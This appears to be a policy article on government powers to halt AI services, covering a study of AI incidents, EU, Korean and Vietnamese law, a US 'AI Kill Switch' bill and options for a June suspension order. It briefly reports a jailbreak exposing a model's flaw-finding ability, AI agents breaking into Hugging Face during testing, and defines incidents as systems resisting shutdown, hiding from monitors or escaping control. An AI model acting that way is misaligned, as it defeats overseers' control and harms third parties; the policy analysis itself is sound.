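Age or citizenship checks let people an order does not cover keep using a service, but every user has to prove they are eligible. Suppose a service must exclude foreign nationals, and 9 million of its 10 million users in the United States are eligible to stay. It would have to ask millions of Americans for a passport or similar proof. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of the eligible users, 90,000 people would lose access.

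Collecting identity documents to verify age creates a risk of leaks. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to prove their age. A chatbot company may hold records of people's illnesses, affairs and legal troubles, so linking those conversations to a passport would make a leak much worse. Some people would stop asking sensitive questions. A privacy regulator that required identity checks could therefore end up harming users' privacy. China's companion apps already run such checks.

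A provider can reduce the loss of privacy by having an outside company check the document and report only "adult" or "not adult". That company should then delete the document and should not learn which chatbot the person uses. Business customers can vouch for their own staff, much as Lutnick approved whole organizations in his June 26 letter. Both methods can fail, because people can borrow accounts and employers can make mistakes. Still, asking every user for a passport makes sense only when the danger is serious and the check would keep out the people causing it.

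### Perez's study of how AI systems are stopped

Perez's evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the method and had two AI models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Removing incidents in which AI played only a minor part left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

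That does not mean regulators should have stepped in 80% of the time, because a car crash that is over in seconds counts as having no stop even if the company withdraws the car the next day. And since the database collects things that went wrong, it may omit systems that someone switched off in time.

Perez then asked what could have stopped those 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone had the means but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing: legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. This is the study's main support for new stopping laws, but it depends heavily on one coding rule, as Perez acknowledges. The rule treats deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap. Both AI models cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those as technical gaps instead would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%:

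(506 − 249) ÷ 632 ≈ 0.41

For systems that act with little supervision, such as robots and driverless cars, technology was the missing part in 30 of 35 cases, even under Perez's rule. A new legal power would not help much with these systems unless companies also had to build a way to use it.

The classifications are somewhat uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled most disagreements with rules fixed in advance, and also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed, changing five.

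Another part of the article surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, a California law on labeling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may resume. The survey covers only instruments written for AI, so it leaves out the data protection, telecom and export laws that Italy, Malaysia and the United States used for their suspensions. Governments therefore have more power to stop AI services than the count of seven indicates, but fewer rules on how to use that power.

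Perez proposes that every company able to halt part of an AI system, including cloud hosts, maintain the means to do so. Officials issuing an emergency order would have to identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and specify what must happen before the service returns and who confirms that it has happened. The order would expire after a short period unless officials justified renewing it. These rules would fix several faults of the June order. Extending the duty to cloud hosts is riskier because attackers could try to trigger each new shutdown mechanism. Perez would require companies to verify that a stop command is genuine and that the sender has authority to give it.

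### Existing powers in Europe and Asia

The EU AI Act lets regulators order changes to AI products or have them taken off the market. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict the system. Article 82 lets authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind ChatGPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

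These articles have applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. A delay would leave Article 82 with little to apply to until then. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez notes that only the organization using the system may press it. An authority must use the slower market surveillance powers instead.

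Article 51(3) of the Digital Services Act lets a national regulator ask a court to block access to a service temporarily, but only after the regulator's other powers have failed. The violation must be causing serious harm and amount to a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Before going to court, the regulator must normally give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The block lasts four weeks, and the court can allow a limited number of extensions. The law covers online intermediaries, so it fits Grok inside X better than a stand-alone chatbot. This procedure protects users from a hasty block, but it would have been far too slow for Grok's images in January, and not every abusive image would count as a threat to life or safety.

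In theory, South Korea can act faster. The head of any central government agency can ask a company for an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the law does not say which agency should act. Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can demand that they do so.

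### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security power to stop a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the next Congress began in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

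The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year. The department would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" when writing the detailed rules, much like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Its options include slowing the model down, disabling one ability and moving customers to an earlier version.

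If the department decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a response proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order might affect them. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

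Anthropic had no such timetable in June. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for return. The department would have to report on each order to Congress, but not to the public.

The bill probably would not have authorized the June order. It defines a covered incident as one in which a system resists shutdown, hides what it is doing from monitors or escapes its operator's control, or in which its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that caused no known damage, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Fable 5 also earned nothing in 2025, which would exempt it if the revenue test applies to individual models rather than to everything a company sells. The department could redefine which companies and systems are covered, but not what counts as an incident.

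Broadband Breakfast points out a similar gap in the bill, which covers neither tests nor systems that outsiders cannot use. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, but that breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

Letting officials suspend a service only after an incident would prevent them from overreacting to an untested report, but a suspension would then be too late to stop the first serious attack. Congress could also let them act on a credible threat, with a much shorter time limit because the evidence would be weaker.

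### Two ways to redesign the June order

One option would have been to restrict a function and leave both models online. The government would have shared the details of Amazon's technique with Anthropic in confidence and given it 24 hours to redirect all requests to check code for security flaws to Opus 4.8. The restriction would have ended when CAISI approved a better filter, or after 14 days unless officials renewed it. Officials could separately have suspended any Mythos 5 partner they had specific reason to distrust.

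Most Fable 5 users would then have kept the model for other work, with no need to sort them by nationality. Most security teams would have kept Mythos 5. But a filter built in 24 hours would probably have blocked more ordinary debugging than the one Anthropic finished in late June. Someone with a different jailbreak could still have reached Fable 5's full ability. The Commerce Department also had no obvious power to restrict a function for Americans, so this option would have needed Anthropic's agreement or a new law.

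The other option would have been an openly worldwide five-day suspension, renewable only for new reasons. The order would have specified the test that Fable 5 had to pass. It would have exempted trusted Mythos 5 partners from the start, perhaps using the list of 111 organizations the administration had already approved. This too would have required a law that covers American users.

Fable 5's customers would still have lost access on the night of June 12, but they would have known when officials had to decide again. If officials had renewed the suspension once, the model would have returned on June 22, nine days earlier than it did. That date is optimistic because the government's testers rejected Anthropic's first changes, and with several renewals the suspension could still have lasted 19 days. The exempt security teams would have gained more than customers because they could have kept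 looking for flaws throughout the suspension.

Restricting the function looks better on the evidence now public, because weaker models could match what Amazon's technique had extracted. Officials did not know that on June 12. A five-day suspension would have given them time to run the comparison, and they could then have replaced the suspension with the narrower restriction.
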